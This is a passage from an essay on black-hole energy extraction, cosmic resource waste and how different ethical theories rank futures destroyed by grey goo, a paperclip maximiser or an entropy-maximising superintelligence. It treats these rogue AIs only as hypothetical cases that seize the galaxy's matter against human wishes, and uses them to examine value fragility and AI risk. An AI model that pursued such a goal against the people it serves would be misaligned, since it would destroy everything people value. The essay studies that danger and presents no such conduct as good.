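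Replicators that could fuse hydrogen would do more lasting damage. Even then, the helium they left would have 99.3% of the hydrogen's mass, and a later agent could still use a black hole to get energy from it.

### How much energy a kilogram can give

Fusing hydrogen into helium turns 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. A star left to itself fuses only part of its hydrogen, so Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over its whole life.

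Matter falling towards a black hole can release far more energy. Gas almost always has some sideways motion, so it settles into a spinning accretion disc. Friction heats the disc, the heat escapes as light, and the gas spirals inwards until it reaches the last stable orbit and plunges in. Gas around a hole that does not spin has radiated 1 − √(8/9), or 5.7%, of its mass by then. A spinning hole drags space round with it, which lets gas orbit closer and radiate more. *Kinetic Effects on Turbulence Driven by the Magnetorotational Instability* gives a theoretical limit of 42.3%. According to Fabian and Lasenby (2019), in *Astrophysical Black Holes*, light from the disc slows the hole and probably keeps its spin below 99.8% of the maximum, which lowers the limit to 32%. They estimate that accretion may have supplied 20 to 30% of all the energy released since the first atoms formed.

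The hole's rotation is another source. Pinochet (2025), in *Rotating black holes*, derives the limit from Hawking's theorem that a horizon cannot shrink. A hole with the greatest possible spin has half the horizon area of a non-spinning hole of the same mass. If an agent slows it to a stop, its final area must be at least as large as its initial one, so its initial mass M_i and final mass M_f must satisfy

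$$M_f \ge \frac{M_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and at most 29% of the mass can come out as energy. In a method that Roger Penrose proposed in 1969, an object flies into the region just outside the horizon, where everything has to turn with the hole, and splits in two. One piece falls in on a path that reduces the hole's energy, and the other flies out with more energy than the whole object brought in. The yield drops quickly with spin. A hole at 90% of the maximum could give up 15% of its mass, and one at half the maximum only 3.4%.

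The table compares these yields, taking the world's energy use as 6.2 × 10²⁰ joules a year.

| Process | Share of mass turned into energy | Mass needed to supply the world for a year |
|---|---|---|
| A star left to shine | 0.07% | 10,000 tonnes |
| Complete fusion of hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 1,000 tonnes |
| Accretion, hole not spinning | 5.7% | 120 tonnes |
| Accretion, highest attainable spin | 32% | 22 tonnes |
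| Accretion, theoretical limit | 42% | 16 tonnes |
| Slowing a spinning hole | up to 29% | 24 tonnes |
| Evaporation | nearly 100% | 7 tonnes |

An agent could also combine methods. *Extracting Energy from Accretion into Kerr Black Hole* proposes feeding a black hole until it spins fast, then cutting off the supply of matter while magnetic fields transfer the hole's spin energy to the disc. Repeating this cycle would turn about 43% of the infalling mass into radiation.

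### Evaporation as a power source

Evaporation has the highest yield and is the hardest to use. A hole with the mass of the Sun emits about 9 × 10⁻²⁹ watts. Power is proportional to 1/M², where M is the hole's mass, so a useful hole would have to be tiny. By the simplest formula, a hole of a billion kilograms would produce 3.6 × 10¹⁴ watts, some 18 times the world's consumption, and would need about four grams of matter a second to keep its mass steady. It would be hundreds of times smaller than a proton, and perhaps half its energy would leave as neutrinos, which pass through almost anything.

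Crane and Westmoreland (2009), in *Are Black Hole Starships Possible*, proposed making such holes with a gamma-ray laser containing about a billion tonnes of lasing material, and judged this just on the edge of possibility. Two later findings make the method look less likely to work. In 2024 Álvaro Álvarez-Domínguez and colleagues calculated that light cannot form a black hole in any realistic situation, because at such intensities it turns into pairs of particles that carry the energy away. *Quantum-Mechanical Suppression of Accretion by Primordial Black Holes* (2024) pointed out that radiation from an asteroid-mass hole might stop it from taking in any matter. A billion-kilogram hole is thousands of times lighter than that and would radiate far more strongly.

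### Why a careful civilisation might make black holes

Accretion, in which matter falls into a black hole through a disc, is the best method of extracting energy from matter that astronomers have seen working. At the attainable limit, it yields nearly 500 times as much energy from a star's matter as the star would give off by shining until it died. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) calculates that the disc around a black hole of 20 solar masses could give out as much power as 64,000 Suns. If the disc turned a tenth of its matter into energy, sustaining that output would take slightly more than the mass of the Moon each year. Black holes could also be used for computing. *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (2023) argues that nothing stores quantum information more efficiently.

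An entropy maximiser would also feed black holes, but would let as little energy as possible escape. Light that escapes from the disc around a black hole carries away mass that would have produced more entropy inside the hole. So the AI would collect only enough energy to run its machinery, and would drop stars in whole where it could. A civilisation that extracted 32% of the mass as energy would be left with a fast-spinning hole with about a quarter of the entropy the AI could get from the same matter. The two results would look much alike from far away, but the civilisation would have had the energy to use.

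No method of extracting energy from a black hole returns the iron or carbon that fell in, so an agent that needs building material has a reason to prevent black holes from forming. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in black holes. A civilisation could prevent this by adding about three Earth masses of dust a year to the galaxy's gas clouds, so that they cooled quickly and broke up into smaller stars. An entropy maximiser would do the opposite and keep the gas warm.

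### Black holes as heat sinks

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer that can get rid of its waste heat somewhere colder needs less energy. In *the ultimate refrigerator*, a post to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (1997) pointed out that black holes are the coldest places available. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. At the temperature of a black hole with the Sun's mass, the minimum is about 6 × 10⁻³¹ joules, some 50 million times less. Dai suggested building an insulating shell around the black hole, or orbiting it with radiators pointed inwards. If this is the only efficient way to get so cold, all sufficiently advanced civilisations should live near black holes, though they would be hard to detect because they would give off so little radiation.

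Sandberg liked the idea but replied the next day that a black hole's small area limits how much entropy it can take in each second, and that a speck of dust falling in would release a burst of radiation. The first problem is severe, because a radiator at twice the temperature of a solar-mass hole gives off so little heat that, on a rough estimate, the computer could erase fewer than 10,000 bits a second, slower than a telephone modem of the time. With the radiator at 1 kelvin, the computer could erase about 4 × 10²⁴ bits a second, but would save only about 60% of the energy per bit.

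Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala (2016), in *Life under a black sun*, worked out how much power an agent could get from the difference in temperature. Their shell absorbs heat from the sky, runs an engine on it and sends the waste to the hole. However large the shell, the power cannot exceed

$$P_{\max} = \frac{27}{256}\,\sigma A\,T_{\text{sky}}^4$$

where A is the surface area the hole appears to have from far away and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. A hole of one solar mass gives 250 watts, enough for a few light bulbs. The one at the centre of the Milky Way gives 4 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 200 times what the world uses. As a heat sink, then, a black hole offers either great efficiency or reasonable speed, and a civilisation would need a good deal of patience to benefit from the first.

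### Whether to wait for a colder universe

In their aestivation hypothesis, Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should gather its resources early and then sleep until the universe is colder (to aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer). The sky cools as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its lowest temperature, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. By Landauer's limit, a joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. The mass of the Earth, turned into energy and used at that temperature, would power more computing than the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

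In practice it would probably wake sooner, because below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of memory errors. In one of the paper's examples, a civilisation spread across a supercluster of galaxies runs at that temperature on the output of one large power station and could continue for 6 × 10⁴⁴ years.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that computing uses up something other than energy. The scarce resource is negentropy, the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have. One bit of it pays for erasing one bit of memory at any temperature, so the number of erasures a system can support is

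$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{\ln 2}$$

An agent with a hot block and a cold block can run an engine between them to power the eraser, and put the unwanted entropy into the cold block, until both blocks reach the same temperature. None of the entropy goes into the sky, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. Bennett and colleagues argue that Sandberg and colleagues assumed a store of energy that could do work but could not absorb entropy, so all the entropy had to go into the sky.

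Waiting does pay once everything within reach has come to the same temperature. If that matter is r times as hot as the sky, Bennett and colleagues calculate that the number of further erasures is

$$N = \frac{C\,(r - 1 - \ln r)}{k \ln 2}$$

where C is the matter's heat capacity. An agent that waits until the sky is a thousand times colder than the matter gets about 3,200 times as many erasures as one that acts when it is only twice as cold. But the present universe is full of hot stars and cold dust and is nowhere near that stage.

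Bennett and colleagues have the better argument on the thermodynamics. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the hypothesis fairly, and their account relies only on the ordinary rules for heat engines. They concede that their model of the sky is crude, and that waiting might bring no benefit even at the end if the model included more cosmology. The two sides still agree that an agent should take control of matter early, before natural processes waste it.

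Their reply leaves gravity out when counting negentropy. If gravity should be included, an AI that collapsed all the galaxy's stars into one black hole would use up enough negentropy to erase about 6 × 10⁹⁸ bits. Nobody knows how to exploit more than a tiny part of that, and the limits on heat sinks suggest that exploiting it would be extraordinarily slow.

### Ordinary waste

Natural processes waste resources without any AI or replicators. The Milky Way's stars give out about 10³⁷ watts, and as far as anyone knows, nobody uses more than a minute fraction of it. In one second they emit as much energy as the world would use in 16 million billion years at present rates. Each year the light carries away the mass of nearly two Jupiters, about three parts in a hundred trillion of the stars' mass, and it soon becomes too thinly spread to collect. A civilisation that arrived a billion years late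 would find nearly all of the matter still there, but many of the brightest stars would have burnt out.

Careful use could make a star last far longer than it would naturally. *Black Holes* (2011) cites an estimate by David Criswell that a civilisation using only a planet's worth of power could live on matter lifted out of its star for up to two million times the present age of the universe.

Competition could waste resources faster. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star when nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. After enough generations, the frontier belongs to the descendants of those who cared most about speed. They turn everything that grows quickly into new ships and move on. At the very front, so many ships fail that, on average, only one of those launched from each star founds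 another colony.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Surrounding a star with collectors or mining its gas takes too long for colonists in a hurry, so most starlight and stellar matter would remain for slower people who came later. Hanson's result depends on colonists making short hops over many generations. *Space races* contrasts it with long-range settlement of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe, which takes few generations and uses limited resources.

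A civilisation that wasted nothing would still eventually turn its resources into heat. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models societies that do this deliberately, perhaps by feeding microscopic black holes, but calls its estimates of their speed "effectively pure guesses".

| Cause | What it uses up | How fast | What a later agent could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
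| Grey goo on Earth | Living things and about 10²³ joules | Hours to years | The atoms, but not the species |
| Replicators across the galaxy | Planets, and starlight while the machines run | At least 100,000 years | The stars' remaining fuel and the planets' material |
| Hanson's colonists | Whatever gives a quick return | As fast as the frontier moves | Most starlight and stellar matter |
| Unused starlight | About 0.07% of a star's mass | Millions to trillions of years | The rest of the star's mass, but not the light |
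| Entropy maximiser | Nearly all stars and planets | Hundreds of millions of years or more | Almost nothing |

The maximiser's work would remain largely reversible until each star reached the black hole. Stopping the Sun in its orbit would expel about 7% of its mass as exhaust, and anyone who took over during its 40-million-year fall could save the rest. Once the Sun had crossed the horizon, a later agent could get energy back only from the hole's spin or its evaporation. A thorough maximiser would leave no spin, because a hole of a given mass has the most entropy when it does not rotate. The hole could still power accretion, but only if an agent brought matter from elsewhere. Otherwise, the only energy source would be the hole's own radiation, about one photon every fifty years, with a wavelength of a few trillion kilometres.

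## What value would be lost, and on which ethical views

The usual argument that these scenarios would be worse than the death of everyone alive has three steps. A galaxy's resources could support an enormous number of good lives, grey goo or an entropy maximiser would make almost all of those lives impossible, and so far more value would be lost than through the deaths alone. Physics supports only the first two steps. The third depends on whether it is bad that people who could have lived never do, which philosophers dispute.

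### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives could be supported by the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it contains 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ of these, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences, Bostrom also gives an estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which puts the loss at more than 10¹³ lives a second.

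On the second estimate, the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars could support 10²¹ people at a time, more than 100 billion for each person alive today. Over a billion years, that comes to 10²⁸ lives. If grey goo killed everyone on Earth and nobody ever settled the galaxy, it would end eight billion lives and prevent about 10¹⁸ times that number.

Bostrom assumes that most of these lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption for such an advanced civilisation. The argument does not depend on a utilitarian theory of what makes a life good. People who value friendship, noble character or beauty can accept it too, provided they think that more of these things is better and that it does not matter when they exist.

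Figures like these seem to make speed urgent, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more. Suppose a settled future would last T years and be worth v a year. If people start d years late, and there is a probability r that they never start at all, the expected value is

$$V = (1-r)(T-d)\,v$$

When T is a billion years and r is small, a delay of ten million years reduces the total by about 1%, as does one extra percentage point of risk. Any realistic delay would be far shorter. For a single galaxy, this comparison probably understates the case for safety. If a civilisation can continue until its fuel runs out, starting late loses only the fuel wasted in the meantime, which is a tiny share of the total even over a billion years.

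Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the loss from delaying space settlement, but many writers now use it for the loss from never settling space. A forum's reference page, *Astronomical waste*, suggests keeping Bostrom's meaning and using "astronomical stakes" for the larger loss.

### The argument that value is fragile

Grey goo and similar scenarios also appear in arguments about how closely a powerful agent's goals must match human values. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals". He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but does not dislike boredom, so it replays one perfect experience for ever. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it has. A third makes real discoveries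 but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

Yudkowsky does not expect competition or intelligence to give an agent a value it lacks. Any agent has to try new things for a while to find out what works, but most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best thing they had found. People want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted possible futures into seven grades:

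| Grade | What the future is like |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | It achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | It is at least as good as filling space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | It contains a lot of experience and is no worse than empty space |
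| Unconscious Meh | It is no worse than empty space, but contains little or no experience |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than empty space |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows |

A galaxy of grey goo, paperclips or black holes belongs in the category Soares calls Unconscious Meh if the machines feel nothing. He expects a superintelligent AI built with anything like the methods of 2022 to produce a future of that kind. He thinks an alien species would probably do better, since evolution might have given it some values that people recognise. His odds imply an 82% chance of one of the two utopias if humans never build superintelligence but keep control of their part of the universe. He called all his numbers rough and off-the-cuff.

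The entropy maximiser is weak evidence that value is fragile. Its goal is unrelated to human values, so it illustrates only that a powerful agent with such a goal would leave nothing people care about. The fragility thesis concerns goals that nearly match human values, and it needs a separate argument. In everyday situations, agents with similar goals would act similarly. But a powerful optimiser searches far beyond those situations for whatever scores highest on its own goal, and at such extremes a high score on one goal may not predict the score on the other.

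The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, replies that this argument applies to humans as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most charities, but classical utilitarians would fill a galaxy with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith also has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience for ever. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would ruin the future as thoroughly as a paperclip maximiser. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people can trust only themselves, and not even themselves after reading a book that slightly changes their values. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would, and suggests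 that this may show where quick claims about the fragility of value go wrong.

The damage also depends on the kind of mistake. *On the fragility of values*, a forum post, describes one that is almost harmless. Let U measure everything people value, and let W be some irrelevant extra that can only vary between 0 and 1. An AI maximises U + W by mistake. If a is the best outcome according to U, and b is the outcome the AI chooses, then

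$$U(b) + W(b) \ge U(a) + W(a), \quad\text{so}\quad U(b) \ge U(a) - 1$$

The AI's choice is at most one unit worse than the best possible outcome, which hardly matters if U is in the billions. This proof covers a small addition to the right goal but not an omission from it, which is the mistake in all three of Yudkowsky's examples.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a civilisation could make that kind of mistake without any rogue AI. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom, peace and plenty, with hardly any animal suffering. Such a society might still treat conscious software as property, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or act on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well, without its contented citizens ever noticing.

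In their simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Their figures correspond to five factors:

$$V = x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4 x_5$$

The average future then scores 0.03, while the top one in a thousand score at least 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth averages 0.73 across the five, but its value is only 0.03.

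These results depend on multiplying the factors instead of adding them. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying by comparing a future to an individual life, which severe depression can spoil even when everything else is going well. Multiplying is plausible for some factors, such as whether anyone is conscious. It is less plausible for variety, because a galaxy of happy but very similar people seems a good deal better than nothing.

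### Five outcomes compared

Take five possible futures for the galaxy, and suppose that nobody lives in it now except on Earth:

- Grey goo consumes all life on Earth and goes no further.
- Replicators spread across the galaxy and consume its planets.
- An entropy maximiser drops the stars into one black hole.
- A paperclip maximiser turns everything it can into paperclips.
- The galaxy fills with 10²¹ conscious beings whose lives are worse than not existing.

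The first four kill everyone alive today, and for the moment suppose that the machines feel nothing.

Total utilitarianism adds up the wellbeing in all lives, whoever lives them and whenever. On this view the first four futures are almost equally bad, because each prevents the same 10²⁸ good lives. Goo that never leaves the Earth destroys a negligible part of the galaxy, but it kills the only people who could have settled the rest. The four futures differ in what they leave for another species to use. Suppose there is one chance in a million that such a species will evolve and make equally good use of the galaxy. The galaxy that Earth-bound goo leaves untouched is then worth 10²² lives in expectation, over a trillion times as many as are alive now. Galaxy-wide replicators would leave most of the stars' fuel. A paperclip maximiser would burn the fuel and guard the paperclips, and the black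 hole would leave almost nothing to use. The galaxy of suffering is by far the worst future. If each of its lives is as bad as a good life is good, the loss compared with a happy galaxy is twice as large as if the galaxy were empty.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On these views, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the absence of later generations harms no one. Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years of life per person, which for eight billion people comes to 320 billion years. This loss is the same whether the machines stop at the Earth or consume the galaxy. If an entropy maximiser left the Earth alone for a thousand years, nobody alive today would lose anything, unless treatments that stop ageing had kept them alive until then.

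According to Bostrom, people alive today have a great deal to lose from both extinction and delay if they have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy the resources of the stars. On person-affecting views, speed must therefore be weighed against safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with a successful superintelligence, going ahead increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. A total utilitarian would reject the same gamble because it also risks 10²⁸ later lives.

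Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the accelerationist position in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to criticism on the paper's forum page, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct overall. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated ethics.

A strict person-affecting view cannot easily explain why the galaxy of suffering is bad. If not being created isn't bad for possible people, it is hard to see how creating them can be wrong, even when their lives are miserable. Most people who like this approach therefore adopt an asymmetry, on which creating a happy person is neutral but creating a miserable one is bad. The asymmetry ranks the galaxy of suffering last, but philosophers have struggled to find a consistent theory that supports it.

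### Why an empty galaxy might be better than a full one

Suffering-focused ethics gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far greater than all that has ever existed on Earth. Such suffering could occur in a galaxy where nearly everyone is happy. If one life in a million is terrible, a population of 10²¹ includes 10¹⁵ terrible lives at any time, more than 100,000 times the present population of the Earth.

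Let f be the fraction of lives that are terrible, and suppose that each of them counts w times as much as one happy life. The populated galaxy is better than an empty one only if

$$w < \frac{1-f}{f}$$

If f is one in a million, a populated galaxy is better than an empty one only if w is less than about a million. Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, set w at 1 and so prefer the populated galaxy. Someone who sets w at ten million would prefer the empty one.

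Other people reject the trade. Some think no number of pleasant lives can make up for torture, so there is no finite w. Others, following ideas that Sotala and Gloor find in Epicurus and in Buddhism, think happiness is simply the absence of suffering. An empty galaxy contains no suffering, so on this view adding happy people cannot improve it. Many also point out that nobody suffers from not having been born.

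Caring only about preventing suffering reverses the utilitarian order of the first four futures. If the goo stops at the Earth, new creatures might still evolve and suffer around 100 billion stars. A galaxy with nearly all its matter in one black hole could hardly ever support anyone again, so on this view it is probably the best of the five futures.

Someone can prefer an empty galaxy without recommending that anyone empty it. The first four futures begin with the killing of eight billion people, which is wrong on any view that gives people a right not to be killed. Sotala and Gloor write that some suffering-focused views also count being killed against one's will as a harm. They also describe how a superintelligent AI could prevent suffering as well as cause it, so a populated galaxy might contain someone able to reduce suffering. Where preventing extinction and preventing suffering conflict,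 they recommend looking for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other and that people with different values could cooperate on.

### Valuing life or complexity

Some people think that living or complex things have value whether or not they can feel. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose organised complexity as a value that any intelligent being could accept, including machines and extraterrestrials. They measure a thing's organised complexity by the computing time needed to produce it, rather than in bits, so living beings, books and scientific theories rank highly.

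The entropy maximiser shows why views that value complexity don't measure it in bits. Specifying the exact state of a black hole made from all the galaxy's stars would take about 6 × 10⁹⁸ bits, far more than for anything else made from the same matter. Yet from outside, its mass, spin and electric charge completely describe it. Grey goo is slightly better on these views because each replicator is an intricate machine, but once somebody has designed one, making copies takes hardly any further work. On these views, grey goo on Earth would destroy the results of more than three billion years of evolution and replace them with a single design.

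The galaxy of suffering could come first in this ranking, since miserable creatures can still have elaborate bodies, languages and histories. Valuing life simply as life also has an awkward result, because a galaxy of grey goo contains far more life than the Earth does now if self-copying machines count as alive. Most people would presumably respond by requiring that life be varied, or by admitting that they care about feelings too.

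Others looked for moral guidance in thermodynamics before effective accelerationists did. Vidal and Heylighen's *Ethics and complexity* lists several attempts, including one by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald in 1912. Ostwald's rule was not to waste energy but to use it, and an entropy maximiser would violate that rule as fully as possible.

| View | The five futures, best first | A happy populated galaxy against an empty one |
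|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Goo on Earth, goo across the galaxy, paperclips, black hole, suffering | Enormously better |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry | The first four tie, then suffering | Better only for people who would exist anyway |
| Strongly suffering-focused | Black hole, paperclips, goo across the galaxy, goo on Earth, suffering | Worse, if it contains enough severe suffering |
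| Organised complexity | Suffering, goo on Earth, goo across the galaxy, paperclips, black hole | Much better |

The order among the middle places is often uncertain. Paperclips, for instance, might be easier or harder to recycle than dead replicators.

If someone unsure which ethical view is right averages across them, the result depends heavily on how the views are put on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On one of the three views they consider, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 1 on every view, the cautious plan averages about 0.5 and the ambitious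 plan about −333, nearly all of it from the score for dystopia on that one view. Another way of matching the scales makes the ambitious plan the better choice.

### Tiny probabilities and distant times

A total utilitarian has to worry about even very unlikely losses if they are large enough. Reducing the risk of losing 10²⁸ lives by one part in 10¹⁸ would save ten billion lives in expectation, which is more than everyone alive. But nobody can estimate a risk to 18 decimal places, and an action meant to reduce it by that much might just as easily increase it by the same amount.

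One way to make tiny chances of huge gains matter less is to put an upper limit on value, so that each additional good galaxy adds less than the one before. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this helps. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that everything people could ever do would add only a tiny fraction to its value. Over so small a range, value would rise almost in proportion to the number of good galaxies even with an upper limit, so tiny chances of huge gains would matter as much as before.

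The limit could apply only to the difference that humanity makes, but this has strange results if happiness and suffering cancel out before the limit applies. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of misery that exactly balance would be no better than extinction. If one happy solar system is enough to come close to the limit, adding it would make this future nearly perfect.

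A better answer is to avoid arguments that rely on tiny chances. Anyone seeking money to prevent an AI from collapsing stars would have to show that the risk is large enough to estimate. Bostrom's case for safety does not depend on that particular risk, because his example is a one-percentage-point reduction in the total chance of losing the future from any cause.

The stakes also shrink if future lives count for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now is worth about 1/21,000 of a life today. After 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross the galaxy, the factor is 10⁻⁴³², so even 10²¹ people count for effectively nothing. At 0.01% a year, 10²¹ people at that date count for as much as 4.5 × 10¹⁶ people today. Bostrom says that his conclusion holds under some discounting, but judging by these figures, the rate would have to be very low.

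There are good reasons to discount the future for uncertainty, since future people may never exist, but their happiness is not worth less if they do. If we also discounted happiness by 1% a year for time alone, someone in the year 1026 should have preferred saving one neighbour to saving 20,000 people alive today, which few would accept.

### Could the machines themselves matter?

The comparison assumed that the machines feel nothing, which seems safe for grey goo. Freitas's smallest replicator has about a thousandth as many atoms as a bacterium and only follows a copying routine. The number of replicators could still matter to anyone who multiplies small chances by large stakes. Consuming life on Earth would produce about 7 × 10³² of them. If each deserved even 10⁻²² as much concern as a person, together they would count for as much as 70 billion people. The same weight would make the Earth's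 bacteria count for 500 million people, yet hardly anyone objects to antibiotics on those grounds.

A superintelligent AI is a more serious candidate for wellbeing than grey goo. An entropy maximiser might be conscious and might enjoy its work. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, the AI would have a great deal of it whether or not it enjoyed anything. But there would be only one such mind, or a limited number, and the AI would eventually drop its own hardware into the black hole.

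A paperclip maximiser might create far more minds. Signals take thousands of years to cross large parts of a galaxy, so it could not direct everything from one place. It would need capable minds near every star to deal with accidents and rivals, and these minds might differ a lot as they adapted to local conditions. The outcome would be much better than "a galaxy of paperclips" suggests if their lives were good, but there would be suffering throughout the galaxy if they lived in constant anxiety about threats to the paperclips. An entropy maximiser would need similar minds for hundreds of millions of years.

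Soares doubts that such machines would be conscious. He thinks human consciousness probably arose from accidents of evolution, and he is 90% confident that fewer than one in a hundred randomly chosen superintelligences would be conscious. He has not published the full theory behind this estimate, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. The value of these futures is therefore uncertain, even though they look barren, and they could be better or worse than an empty galaxy.

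### Would a superintelligence keep a pointless goal?

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) gives a more careful version of the idea that a brilliant mind would give up a pointless goal. Petersen starts from premises that Bostrom accepts, so the orthogonality thesis does not settle whether the idea is right.

Petersen begins by asking what counts as a paperclip. Staples might count, as might clips 20 nanometres long or clips in a world with no paper left. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out what its goal was by looking for the interpretation that best fits its other aims and beliefs.

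A coherent agent also has to agree with its future selves. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about Hortense, who is based on Parfit's man with no concern for future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel. To carry out her plan, she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is hardly a single agent.

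Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there would be no sharp line between an AI's own later versions and separate successors. The AI would expect all of them to carry on its purposes. Petersen argues that it should then see itself as a successor to its designers, and use their purposes to decide what its goal means. For example, an AI told to make paperclips would make useful ones, because people wanted them to hold paper together. There is also no sharp line between the designers and everyone else, so the AI would end up trying to reconcile the aims of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning.

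The weak step in Petersen's argument is from understanding the designers' purposes to adopting them. An AI could know exactly why people wanted paperclips and remain indifferent. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and concedes that his argument may fail for a goal simple enough to specify exactly.

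The goal "maximise entropy" doesn't specify the coarse-graining, the date at which to measure entropy, or whether the cosmic horizon counts. An AI that had to settle these questions might try to work out what its designers wanted, and find that few of them wanted it to make black holes. But a designer could settle all three in a few lines of code, without mentioning anything that people care about. Petersen's argument therefore gives some reason to expect an AI to reconsider a vague entropy goal, but very little reason to expect it to reconsider a precise one. The argument doesn't apply to grey goo, which has no goal to reconsider.

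### Likelier losses

Examples in which everything is destroyed can give a misleading idea of how the future might go wrong. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the common belief that superintelligent AI will lead to either a wonderful or a disastrous future, depending only on whether people give it the right goals. Many intermediate futures are possible, and they raise problems that preventing a paperclip maximiser would not solve, such as who owns the stars and what rights conscious software should have.

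Some of the intermediate losses would be enormous on the total view. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. On that scale, the difference in value between that society and a galaxy-sized black hole is tiny.

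Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the scale, which measures each future against the best one possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. It implies that people should prefer a 60% chance of a near-perfect future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They think the alternatives have worse problems. Even on this scale, a small share of an enormous amount can still be a great deal. In the April 2026 *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren or neutral. Today's world, even with all its suffering removed, might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future. A galaxy of black holes would have none of the hundred billion happy people in common-sense utopia.
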